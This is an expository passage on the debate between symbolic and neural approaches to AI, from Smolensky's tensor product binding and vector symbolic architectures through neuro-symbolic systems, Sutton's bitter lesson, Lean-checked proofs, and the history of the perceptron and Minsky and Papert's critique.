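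The network's patterns for coffee in different contexts overlap enough that it treats them similarly, so they can serve the same purpose as a repeated symbol in a program. In a symbolic expression, the context of "coffee" is the other symbols around it, whereas in a network the context changes the pattern for coffee itself. Transformers later used attention to change the vectors of words such as "bank" according to context.

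### Binding by multiplication

Loose parts of this kind may be enough to represent coffee, but grammar needs something stricter, because adding word vectors loses track of who did what. If cats is (2, 1), dogs is (1, 3) and chase is (1, 1), then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both add up to (4, 5). Smolensky (1990) solved this problem in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* by multiplying the vector for each word, which he called a filler, by a vector for its role before adding.

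Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (1, 1), and leave out the verb for the moment. The tensor product of two vectors, written ⊗, is the grid of numbers that results from multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. For "cats chase dogs", the two products are

$$\text{cats}\otimes\text{subject}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{dogs}\otimes\text{object}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\3&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

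Each row belongs to one entry of the word and each column to one entry of the role. Adding the two grids, and doing the same for the other sentence, gives

$$\text{cats chase dogs}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{dogs chase cats}=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\4&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The sentences now differ. A network can hold either grid as the activities of four units, and every unit may help represent both words.

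Identifying who is doing the chasing requires an unbinding vector for the subject role. Multiplied entry by entry with the subject role and added up, this vector must give 1, and with the object role it must give 0. The vector (1, −1) meets both conditions. Applying it to each row of the first grid gives 3 − 1 = 2 and 4 − 3 = 1, which is (2, 1), or cats. The second grid gives 3 − 2 = 1 and 4 − 1 = 3, which is (1, 3), or dogs. This works because the subject's product contributes its word once and the object's product contributes its word zero times. The unbinding vector for the object is (0, 1), which selects the second column.

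This also avoids the drawback Hinton pointed out in his family-tree network, where one person could have unrelated patterns in different positions. We recover the same vector for cats whether cats were the subject or the object. The older method of giving each role its own group of units is a special case of Smolensky's. If the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first column of the grid is a copy of the subject and the second is a copy of the object.

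### When recovery is exact, and what it costs

Smolensky proved that unbinding is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The word vectors don't have to be independent. Each role in the example above has two numbers, which allows only two independent roles, so there is none left for a verb. If the verb role were (2, 1), it would equal the subject role plus the object role. Putting "chase" in the verb role would then be the same as making it both subject and object, and unbinding the subject would return cats plus chase. With three numbers for each role, the subject can be (1, 0, 0), the object (1, 1, 0) and the verb (0, 0, 1). All three words then come back exactly, and the sentence takes six numbers.

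A network may have to unbind words approximately. The simplest way is to use the role vector itself, which avoids computing anything new. If the role vectors are at right angles to each other, this recovers the word exactly, apart from a change of scale. Otherwise the result also contains the other words, each in proportion to how closely its role vector resembles the one used. In the example, the subject and object roles are at 45 degrees, so this method returns (3, 4), an equal mixture of cats and dogs.

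The same intrusion lets a network of fixed size approximately hold structures that are too big for it to store exactly. A conventional memory stores items without error until its slots are full, and then cannot store any more. Smolensky considered strings of any length, with a random role vector of $N$ numbers for each position. The average intrusion of one position on another shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. By his formula, a network with role vectors of 1,000 numbers can hold about 40 items before the total intrusion is as large as the correct signal. He considered this estimate very conservative, because many of the errors cancel out.

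Nesting is more expensive. In "mice know that cats chase dogs", the whole inner sentence fills the object role of "know", so the network has to multiply its six numbers by the three for that role, making 18. In general, a word of $F$ numbers at depth $d$, with $R$ numbers for each role, takes

$$F \times R^{d}$$

numbers. With 300 for a word and 10 for a role, one level takes 3,000 numbers, two take 30,000 and five take 30 million. Ordinary sentences seldom nest that deeply, but computer programs and proofs often do.

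### Whether the parts do anything

Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that a tensor product's parts cannot cause anything is stronger if the same sum could have come from different parts. Given the two role vectors, only one pair of words produces the grid for "cats chase dogs". With other role vectors, though, the same grid divides into different parts. If the object role were (0, 1), the subject would be (3, 4), a mixture of words rather than a single word. The only thing that could determine which roles are right is how the rest of the network uses the grid.

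One such use is a step that turns "cats chase dogs" into "dogs chase cats". It keeps the first number in each row and replaces the second with the first minus the second. The row (3, 1) becomes (3, 2), and (4, 3) becomes (4, 1), which gives the grid for the reversed sentence. The step swaps any two words in this scheme, including words new to the network, without extracting either one. A symbolic program would have to find the subject, copy it somewhere, move the object into its place and put the subject where the object was.

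Smolensky used cases like this to answer the objection. He divided the explanation between two levels. The symbolic parts explain which thoughts a mind can have and what result each operation gives, and the activities of the units explain how one state leads to the next. He therefore conceded that the symbolic parts do not drive the process as stored symbols drive a program, but denied that this made them useless as explanations. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, defended this division as a way to explain systematicity without a classical symbol system underneath. McLaughlin (1997), in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*, said he had room to answer only part of Smolensky's 67-page reply.

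The concession leaves open Fodor's question of what makes minds systematic, because saying that the vectors happen to have this form doesn't explain why they have it. In 1990, they had it because Smolensky had designed them that way. The position is stronger now that McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, have found that tensor products closely approximate the vectors of networks nobody designed to use them.

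There is some tension between Smolensky's 1990 account, in which representations have exact parts, and his 1988 coffee example, in which the pattern for coffee shifts with context. Smolensky argued that symbols only approximate the processing. A network may represent a sentence as an exact tensor product and still operate on it by balancing many weak constraints at once, so no list of symbolic steps exactly describes what it does. He warned that networks built only to run symbolic programs might be faster and survive damage better, but would be "just as brittle".

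### Vectors that stay the same length

The growth with depth led other researchers to look for ways to bind two vectors without making a larger one. The resulting family of methods goes by the name of vector symbolic architectures, or vector symbolic algebras. In the version that Tony Plate introduced in 1991, the network adds up the entries of the tensor product grid along its diagonals, wrapping round at the edges:

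$$c_k = \sum_j a_j\, b_{k-j}.$$

Multiplying every number in one vector of 1,000 by every number in another gives a grid of a million products. Circular convolution sums these products into a single vector of 1,000 numbers. Because the result is the same size as the inputs, a sentence nested two levels deep still takes 1,000 numbers to represent.

Unbinding recovers a vector only approximately, because it adds noise. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2025) gives the example of a small dog, encoded as *size* bound to *small* plus *species* bound to *dog*. Unbinding *size* gives *small* plus noise that resembles no known vector, because random vectors with this many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another. The system then picks the nearest vector from its list of known vectors, a step called clean-up. The noise grows as the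 structure gets bigger. This kind of binding also ignores order, so "the subject of the object" and "the object of the subject" have the same role vector unless the designer adds something to tell them apart.

With these methods, a rule can itself be a vector. Daniel Rasmussen and Eliasmith used them in 2011 on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out the missing cell in a grid of figures. For each pair of neighbouring cells, their model unbound one from the next to get a vector for the change between them. It then averaged these vectors and applied the average to the cell before the gap to predict the missing one.

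Joffe and Eliasmith tried a harder test, ARC-AGI, in which a solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some change and must apply the same change to a new grid. Their solver represents the objects in the grids as vectors, which help guide its search for a program that makes the change. It solved 94.5% of a set of simplified puzzles and 83.1% of a one-dimensional version, where it beat GPT-4 with a tiny fraction of the computation. On the first ARC-AGI benchmark, it solved 10.8% of the training tasks and 3.0% of the evaluation tasks. OpenAI's o3, a language model with no such scheme built in, had scored about 76% on another set of that benchmark's tasks in December 2024. Vector symbolic methods therefore work as their mathematics predicts and need little computation, but they have not yet given a machine much of the flexibility that Smolensky hoped for.

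### The problem and the procedure

Smolensky did not want networks to replace symbolic theories. He wrote that lower-level sciences usually enrich higher-level ones and explain where they succeed and fail. In 2025, Griffiths and colleagues proposed a different division of labour, using three levels of explanation that the neuroscientist David Marr had set out in his book *Vision* (1982). The computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to reach or approximate that solution. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. For a cash register, the computational level is arithmetic, the algorithmic level might be adding digits from right to left and carrying, and the implementation level is gears or transistors. Marr argued that studying the physical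 parts is not enough, just as nobody could understand bird flight by studying only feathers.

Despite its name, the computational level is not specifically about computers. The same formalism can appear at more than one level. Logic can define which conclusions follow from a set of premises, which is a computational-level account, or it can be an algorithmic-level hypothesis about the steps in a person's reasoning. Griffiths and colleagues think that researchers have often taken evidence for the computational account as evidence for the algorithmic one. People who mostly draw valid conclusions may be applying rules of inference, or they may be using another method that gives approximately the same answers. Griffiths and colleagues place symbolic systems at the computational level and neural networks at the algorithmic level.

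The implementation view puts symbols one level further down. For Fodor and Pylyshyn, thinking consists of steps on symbol structures, and the network is the physical machinery that carries them out, like the gears of a cash register. Griffiths and colleagues say that the evidence usually offered for symbolic steps no longer supports them, because networks now behave in the same ways. But unlike holders of the distributed view, they give symbols a job that vectors can't do, which is to define the problem the network is solving. Without arithmetic, nobody could say what a network trained on it is approximating, or which of its answers are mistakes. Smolensky's symbolic laws instead approximately describe the network's own activity, as Newton's laws approximately describe the particles in a ball. A description of the problem, by contrast, could be entirely right even if nothing inside the network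 resembled a symbol.

Reasoning errors are a natural test of this view. Many people accept the argument that all roses are flowers, some flowers fade quickly, and therefore some roses fade quickly. The argument is invalid, since the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips, but people seem to accept it because its conclusion is true. Griffiths and colleagues point out that knowledge of the world also interferes with language models' judgments of validity. One would expect this from a system that approximates logic by weighing many considerations together. The evidence is not conclusive, because a defender of symbols can say, as Quilty-Dunn and colleagues do about reasoning errors, that the steps are symbolic and something else interferes with them.

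The weakest part of the proposal is its appeal to the networks' training data, because Griffiths and colleagues count natural language as a symbolic system, along with code and mathematics. Code and mathematics clearly qualify, but whether English does is part of the dispute. If people's minds are networks at the algorithmic level, then networks wrote the text, and its regularities may also be only approximately symbolic.

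Griffiths and colleagues allow that a network might produce the behaviour by implementing a traditional symbolic system, or might work so differently that psychology should drop symbols, but they expect the truth to lie between the two. Settling the question will require a closer look inside the networks and an agreed test for whether a network implements a symbolic system. The researchers do not claim that today's networks match human thought or that their proposal is proved.

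## Combining neural networks with symbolic systems

An engineer can connect a neural network to a symbolic program without settling whether the network itself contains symbols. Advocates of combining the two say engineers should do so because each kind of representation is strong where the other is weak.

In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990, reprinted in AI Magazine in 1991), Minsky blamed both symbolic and connectionist researchers for the rift between them. He argued that symbolic researchers had cared so much about logical consistency that their programs could not handle exceptions or use approximate knowledge. Connectionists had given their networks as little structure as possible, hoping the networks would learn the rest. Minsky pointed out that even a seemingly neutral network has a built-in assumption about which things are similar.

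Minsky thought similarity depends on purpose. Two armchairs of the same shape are alike for sitting in, but not for carrying upstairs if one is much heavier. He thought a mind therefore needs several representations of the same thing. Someone who hears "Mary gave Jack the book" may picture the scene, recall how giving usually goes and guess at Mary's motives. When one line of thought gets stuck, another can continue. A mind needs some machinery to manage this switching, and Minsky thought researchers should work on that instead of arguing about which representation was best.

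Marvin Minsky wrote that purely numerical networks were "inherently deficient" at reasoning. That now looks wrong, since language models plan, write programs and prove theorems. But his main criticism was of networks with little structure, which lacked an adequate short-term memory. Attention gives a transformer something close to such a memory.

### Marcus and the copying problem

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that minds have three abilities such networks lacked: they apply rules to variables, build structures out of smaller structures, and keep track of individuals as well as kinds (this dog as well as dogs in general). He accepted that the brain is a network but rejected the claim that a network could explain the mind without these abilities.

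His best-known example is copying. Suppose a network has one input unit and one output unit for each digit of a four-digit string, with hidden units between them, and learns to reproduce 1010, 0100 and 1110. Given 1111, people who have seen the three examples answer 1111, but the network answers 1110. This happens because the learning rule described earlier changes a weight in proportion to the activity of the sending unit. Every training string ended in 0, so the last input unit was never active and its weights never changed, while the last output unit learned to stay off. Training on more strings ending in 0 would not help, whereas the rule "output *x*" works for any digit.

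A designer can avoid the problem by using the same weights for every position, so that what the network learns about the first digit also applies to the last. Transformers share weights in this way, and language models copy digits easily. Marcus answered that such a network has an operation on variables built into it. That is a fair description of the design, but it has the same difficulty as the implementation view, because any network that succeeds can then count as symbolic.

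In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) turn the argument into a programme for engineers. They say that neural networks need a lot of data, don't easily absorb expert knowledge, give answers that break known constraints, and perform worse when the world differs from their training data. Pure logic struggles with raw perception. Even a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels has $2^{256}$ possible forms, about $10^{77}$, which is too many for anyone to write rules for them all.

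They also cite tests by researchers at Apple and Salesforce in which language models struggled to carry out long procedures exactly, and conclude that a logical solver separate from the model is "unavoidable". This conclusion is too strong for the evidence, since a failure in 2025 doesn't show that later models will fail. Their judgment that language models are probably unreliable for complex reasoning is already out of date, given the mathematical results of 2026. Their broader claim, that neuro-symbolic methods are probably necessary but not sufficient for progress, is more modest.

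### A network that guides a search

The label "neuro-symbolic" covers a wide range of systems. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets out five categories that the computer scientist Henry Kautz proposed in a 2020 lecture. The first includes any system that takes in and puts out symbols but does all its processing with a neural network. By that standard every neural language model is neuro-symbolic, because text consists of symbols, and supporters of the distributed view would have no objection to it. The dispute is about systems in which a separate symbolic component does some of the processing.

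DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is the classic case. A typical Go position allows about 250 moves, so a program cannot look far ahead by trying everything. AlphaGo had one network that suggested promising moves and another that estimated who was winning. An ordinary program used the rules of Go to build an explicit tree of possible continuations. At each point in the tree, it followed the move with the highest value of

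$$Q + \frac{P}{1+N},$$

leaving out a scaling factor. $P$ is the probability that the first network gives the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has already tried it, and $Q$ is the average result of those tries, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.3. Before any tries, $Q$ is 0 for both, so A scores higher and the search tries it first. If the position after A is valued at −0.2, which is slightly bad, A's score falls to −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1, and the search switches to B. If the position after B is valued at 0.1, B's score is 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25, so the search tries B again. After thousands of tries, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often, which may well be B even though the network alone would have played A.

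Search greatly strengthened AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned entirely by playing itself. DeepMind reported in 2017 that its network had a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. On that scale, a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games for every one it loses. But the network had learned by imitating the moves that the search selected, so its strength without search also came partly from searching. Goel counts AlphaGo's tree search as symbolic machinery and thinks that arguments over whether the neural or the symbolic half supplies the real power produce "much heat but little insight".

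### A network that writes and a program that checks

In a second arrangement, the network produces a formal statement and a symbolic program works on it. Early versions translated questions into a form that a reliable program could answer, as when a ChatGPT extension turned a question about the distance from Chicago to Tokyo into a query for the calculating service Wolfram Alpha. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry alternated between a language model, which suggested an extra point or line to draw in a diagram, and a deduction program, which worked out what followed.

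Proof checkers such as Lean are the strictest example. Here is a complete Lean proof that *p* implies *p*, the theorem that the Logic Theorist's methods reached by search:

```
theorem same (p : Prop) : p → p := fun h => h
```

The statement is between the second colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after it. The proof amounts to the instruction "given a proof *h* of *p*, return *h*". Lean checks that the result is a proof of *p*. If a network had produced the same proof for `p → q`, Lean would have rejected it, however convincing the network's explanation was.

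This strictness is also a nuisance, because one missing condition can make Lean reject a proof whose outline is sound. *From Sorry to QED* (Feng, 2026) describes MathEye, a system that replaces the failing steps with placeholders. It then analyses how the gaps depend on one another, picks the least demanding set of questions whose answers would complete the proof, and puts them to a mathematician in ordinary language. MathEye completed 28 of 30 test problems and cut the number of questions by 55%.

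### Constraints in training

Symbolic knowledge can also shape the weights during training. Suppose a network looks at a picture and gives separate probabilities of 0.6 that it shows a cat, 0.5 a dog and 0.1 a horse. The designer knows that exactly one of these is right. According to the network's figures, the chance of that is

$$(0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.9) + (0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.9) + (0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.1) = 0.47.$$

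Semantic loss adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of this probability. Here the penalty is 0.76. If the network's outputs changed to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the probability would rise to 0.82 and the penalty would fall to 0.20. Backpropagation therefore pushes the network towards choosing one animal, even for unlabelled pictures.

The rule affects only training, so the finished network can still break it. Belle and Marcus acknowledge this, and also that a network can satisfy a rule while learning something other than what its designers intended. For example, designers might train a driving system with the rule that a car stops for a red light or a pedestrian. If the system confuses pedestrians with red lights, it still stops at the right times, so the rule can't expose the mistake.

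### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training systems by trial and error with rewards), made the best-known argument against building knowledge into AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) says he thinks the same pattern has repeated over 70 years. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which always helps in the short term and satisfies them. Later the gains level off, and the knowledge may even hold back progress. The breakthrough then comes from a general method that makes better use of growing computing power.

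His examples come from four fields. Chess researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game lost to massive search in 1997 and complained that people didn't play that way. In Go, twenty years later, enormous efforts to avoid search proved useless or worse once programs used search and learned from self-play on a large scale. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Early computer vision methods looked for edges and simple solid shapes, but modern neural networks do much better with very little of this knowledge built in.

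Sutton gives several reasons why built-in knowledge does harm in the long run. It takes researchers' time away from general methods, and they become attached to it. It tends to complicate programs in ways that make extra computing power harder to use. He also thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so people should build in only methods for discovering ideas such as space, objects and symmetry, rather than look for simple ways to build in the ideas themselves. Search and learning are the two methods that seem to him to scale without limit.

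Sutton objects to relying on human knowledge, whatever its format, so much of his argument is compatible with symbolic methods. A chess program's search is as symbolic as the Logic Theorist, because it goes through explicit positions using explicit rules. His objection applies to Cyc, expert systems and the innate structure that Marcus favours, but not to AlphaGo's pairing of networks with a search tree.

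Sutton's history also simplifies events. Deep Blue, the chess program that won in 1997, judged positions with a formula that its builders had tuned with a grandmaster's help. Within about a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that image networks also depend on human design, a point that symbolicists make in Goel's account. Belle and Marcus add the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which had a good deal of geometry built into its design and whose success contributed to a Nobel Prize in 2024. But AlphaFold 3, released that year, dropped much of the special geometry and handled a wider range of molecules, as Sutton would have predicted.

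Sutton disagrees with the many people who took his essay "The Bitter Lesson" as an argument for making language models larger. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that these models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. His main complaint is that language models have no goal, so they get no feedback in ordinary use on whether what they said was right. Patel objected that a model that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely has the goal of solving the problems. Sutton conceded that mathematics is different, because there a system can have the goal of finding a proof.

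Sutton has since acted on this opinion by founding a company, Oak Lab, to build AI that learns in real time, as Constantin (2026) reported in July in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast with his co-founder, he said language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

### A debate and a survey

Yoshua Bengio also opposed combining neural networks with symbolic systems, though his position was closer to that approach than Sutton's. In a public debate with Marcus in Montréal in December 2019, he agreed that the networks of the time generalised poorly to unfamiliar situations, and that AI needed to reason step by step with variables and reusable pieces of knowledge. But while Marcus wanted hybrid systems with symbolic machinery, Bengio wanted to extend deep learning until networks could do these things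 themselves, using tools such as attention. He thought that classical rules handled uncertainty poorly, and that both generalisation and efficient search needed learned, distributed representations. Today's reasoning models, which learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer, are closer to what Bengio described than to Marcus's hybrids, although they often run code as well.

Both men drew on psychologists' distinction between fast, intuitive and slow, deliberate thinking, which researchers often map onto neural networks and symbolic systems, respectively. Goel warns that the match isn't exact, because fast thinking probably uses both kinds of representation. He also notes that most calls for combining the two approaches came from the symbolic side, in the 1980s and again around 2020.

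A community survey for a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) gives a rough idea of how widespread sympathy for symbolic methods was. Of the 475 respondents, about 260 (slightly over 55%) chose to answer the questions on reasoning. One question asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques AI would need to reach human-level reasoning. Among those who answered, 61.8% said at least 50%, including 24.8% who said 75% or more. The other 38.2% said 25% or less.

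About two-thirds of the 475 respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America. The result may overstate support across the field, because AAAI has long been a home for symbolic research and people who care about formal reasoning were probably more likely to choose the questions about it. It is also hard to define 50% symbolic techniques. AlphaGo could count as anything from a small fraction to half symbolic, depending on whether one measures lines of code, computing time or contribution to its playing strength. The respondents also answered before the mathematical results of 2026, which bear directly on the question.

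### Proofs in Lean

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of new results from an internal model, some with Lean proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release covered 372 of the about 4,000 open problems the model had tried. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Each result took an average of about three hours of the computing available to an ordinary ChatGPT Pro user.

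OpenAI made another release on 26 October, described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It included a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to point in every direction. The model found the proof on 18 October, and the Lean version was ready the next day.

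Supporters of the combination view can point to what Lean adds. Within days of the first release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. When Lean accepts a proof, the reasoning from the formal statement needs no such repairs. Lean can also help train a model, as well as check its answers. DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, learned by trial and error using Lean. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, asked whether OpenAI's model had been developed in a similar way. OpenAI had not described the training, or said whether the model wrote finished proofs that Lean then checked or went back and forth with Lean until a proof worked.

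Those who think networks are enough have a good reply. More than half of the 372 results came without a complete Lean proof, and the local smoothing proof existed before its Lean version did. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, a year after AlphaProof had needed Lean to help reach silver. On this view, Lean makes a network's work more reliable, but that doesn't show that the network reasons the way Lean does. This is a strong argument against the claim that a separate symbolic part is necessary, but a weaker one against the claim that systems with one are more trustworthy, which is mostly what engineers care about.

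Sutton would object on different grounds. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, he cited AlphaGo and AlphaProof as evidence that machines can learn from experience, according to *强化学习之父* ("The Father of Reinforcement Learning"), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai (金, 2026). Belle and Marcus cite AlphaProof as a neuro-symbolic success, and both descriptions fit. For Sutton, Lean is like the rules of Go. It determines whether the system has won, and the system has to discover how to win. But Lean users also rely on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that mathematicians wrote out by hand. A system that draws on this symbolic human knowledge has not learned everything from experience.

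Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement expresses the original problem. The check may also cover only part of a paper. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a case from December, when OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to the conjecture, any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also the same as the ordinary sphere for the purposes of calculus. Lean verified a proof that one exception exists, while the six accompanying papers present an argument that there are infinitely many.

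Marcus and Sutton disagree about built-in knowledge, but both doubt that success in mathematics will carry over easily to other subjects. A program can check whether a proof is correct, so a system can practise without a person marking its work. Marcus wrote in October that the new results might be a step towards general intelligence or only a clever use of Lean in a field where answers can be checked. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result amazing but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months. The proof is 250,000 pages long, far too long for anyone to check by reading.

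## Why symbolic AI prevailed in the 1960s

Sutton's objection to built-in knowledge has a precedent in the 1960s, when research on machines that learned from examples competed with symbolic AI for funding and researchers, and lost. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented the best known of these machines, the perceptron, and led the team that built it at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research.

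### A machine that learned from its mistakes

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, describes the machine in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991). Its eye was a square of 400 light sensors. Wires ran from these, largely at random, to 512 "association units", each of which switched on when enough of its own sensors detected light. This wiring never changed. All the learning took place in the links from the association units to eight response units. Each response unit worked out

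$$o = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_i w_i v_i \ge \theta, \qquad o = 0 \ \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if association unit $i$ is on and 0 if it is off, $w_i$ is the weight of its link, and $\theta$ is a threshold. Small motors turned the dials that held the weights, and the whole thing filled a room.

To train it, someone shows the machine a pattern and compares the output $o$ with the right answer $t$. Each weight then changes by

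$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(t-o)\,v_i ,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If the answer is right, nothing changes. If the unit stayed off when it should have come on, the active links get stronger, and in the opposite case they get weaker. The threshold moves the other way.

Suppose three association units have activities (1, 0, 1) and weights (0.2, 0.4, −0.1), and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and should come on. The weighted sum is only 0.1, so the output unit stays off. With a step of 0.25, the weights become (0.45, 0.4, 0.15) and the threshold drops to 0.25. The second weight stays the same because its association unit was off and did not contribute to the error. The weighted sum is now 0.6, so the output unit comes on.

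Adjusting the weights to correct one pattern can cause an error on another, so it isn't obvious that the corrections ever stop. Rosenblatt proved in 1960 that they do if some set of weights classifies every pattern correctly. Minsky did not believe this at first, and years later said how much he admired Rosenblatt for guessing it. Also in 1960, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff at Stanford University published a similar rule, which makes the correction proportional to the error.

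The condition in Rosenblatt's proof matters a great deal, because for some tasks no weights will do. Take exclusive-or, where a unit with two inputs should come on when exactly one of them is on:

- Neither input on, output 0: $0 < \theta$
- Only input 1 on, output 1: $w_1 \ge \theta$
- Only input 2 on, output 1: $w_2 \ge \theta$
- Both inputs on, output 0: $w_1 + w_2 < \theta$

Adding the two middle lines gives $w_1 + w_2 \ge 2\theta$, and $2\theta$ is more than $\theta$ because $\theta$ is positive. So the last line cannot hold, whatever the weights.

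Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves the exclusive-or problem. This unit turns on only when both inputs are on, and its link to the output unit has a weight of −2. The direct links from the inputs have weights of 1, and the output unit's threshold is 0.5. With both inputs on, the output unit receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off. J. K. Hawkins explained the benefit of such intermediate units in a 1961 review, but added that nobody had found a general way to train them.

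In July 1958 the Navy demonstrated the perceptron with a simulation on an IBM computer. The simulation learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the perceptron's successors to walk, talk and be conscious of their own existence. The perceptron classified a new figure by how much it overlapped with earlier ones, so one that had learned to recognise a square only on the left would not recognise the same square on the right. Rosenblatt openly acknowledged this limitation, and his 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to separate a figure from its background.

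### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Seymour Papert, a South African mathematician who had joined him at MIT, published *Perceptrons* in 1969. They studied an idealised perceptron in which each association unit could compute any function of its inputs, but received inputs from only part of the retina. They called the largest number of points feeding any one unit the perceptron's order. A perceptron of order two can easily compute exclusive-or, because one unit can receive both inputs. They were interested in how the order has to grow as the retina grows.

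To compute parity, the perceptron must determine whether the number of lit points is odd. Suppose that each unit depends on at most $d$ of the retina's $n$ points. If the weighted sum is on the correct side of the threshold for every picture, then so is its average over all pictures with $k$ lit points. That average is a polynomial in $k$ of degree at most $d$. It must be below the threshold at $k = 0$, above it at $k = 1$, below it again at $k = 2$, and so on up to $n$, so it crosses the threshold at least $n$ times. A polynomial of degree $d$ can cross a level at most $d$ times, so $d$ must be at least $n$, and some unit must depend on the entire retina.

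To test for connectedness, a perceptron must determine whether the lit points form a single piece. Suppose three long horizontal bars lie one above another, with a short link at each end that joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. If both links go up, the bottom bar is disconnected, and if both go down, the top bar is. The figure is connected only if one link goes up and the other down, so the correct answer is the exclusive-or of the two ends. When each association unit covers only a small patch, no unit covers both ends, and each end contributes to the sum independently of the other. The inequalities that prevent a two-input unit from computing exclusive-or therefore apply to this perceptron as well. A harder argument shows that even if units can take input from points scattered anywhere, the order grows without limit as the retina gets larger. On a retina of 100 by 100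 points, some units need input from many hundreds of them.

Minsky and Papert had valued the perceptron for combining many small local judgments in parallel, and a unit that needs input from the whole image loses that advantage. They also pointed out that an ordinary serial program can easily check both parity and connectedness. For parity, it reads the points one at a time and flips a switch at each lit one. For connectedness, it starts at any lit point, erases the whole piece that contains it, and checks whether any lit points remain.

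In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved nothing about networks with several layers of adjustable weights. They reported an "intuitive judgement that the extension [to such networks] is sterile", but acknowledged that someone might find a powerful learning theorem and called the question an important research problem.

### Whether the proofs ended the research

In the usual account, Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* set back research on neural networks. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a set of university course notes, contrasts the book's correct theorems with the false conclusions people drew from them, such as that neural networks are useless for vision, and says these conclusions delayed progress by over a decade. Minsky once gave a similar account, telling the writer Jeremy Bernstein in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before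 1969, "but our book put a stop to those".

Olazaran disagrees, both in the thesis and in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). He argues that the results had more than one reasonable interpretation, and that the damning one became official because symbolic AI was by then gaining institutions, funds and authority, and benefited from having no credible rival.

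David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, reviewed Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* in 1970 and pointed out that people can't see parity or connectedness either. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and readers could hardly tell which of the two patterns on the book's cover was connected. Rosenblatt was trying to model human perception, so a machine that failed at these tasks was behaving about as it should. Block also complained that Minsky and Papert had treated the simple perceptron as the finished structure, when its supporters saw it as a "temporary handhold" on the way to networks with more layers and feedback. Widrow told Olazaran that the book was good mathematics about a machine he had already moved on from.

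But Widrow had left the whole subject behind by then, and his reasons are harder to fit into Olazaran's account.

### Three groups

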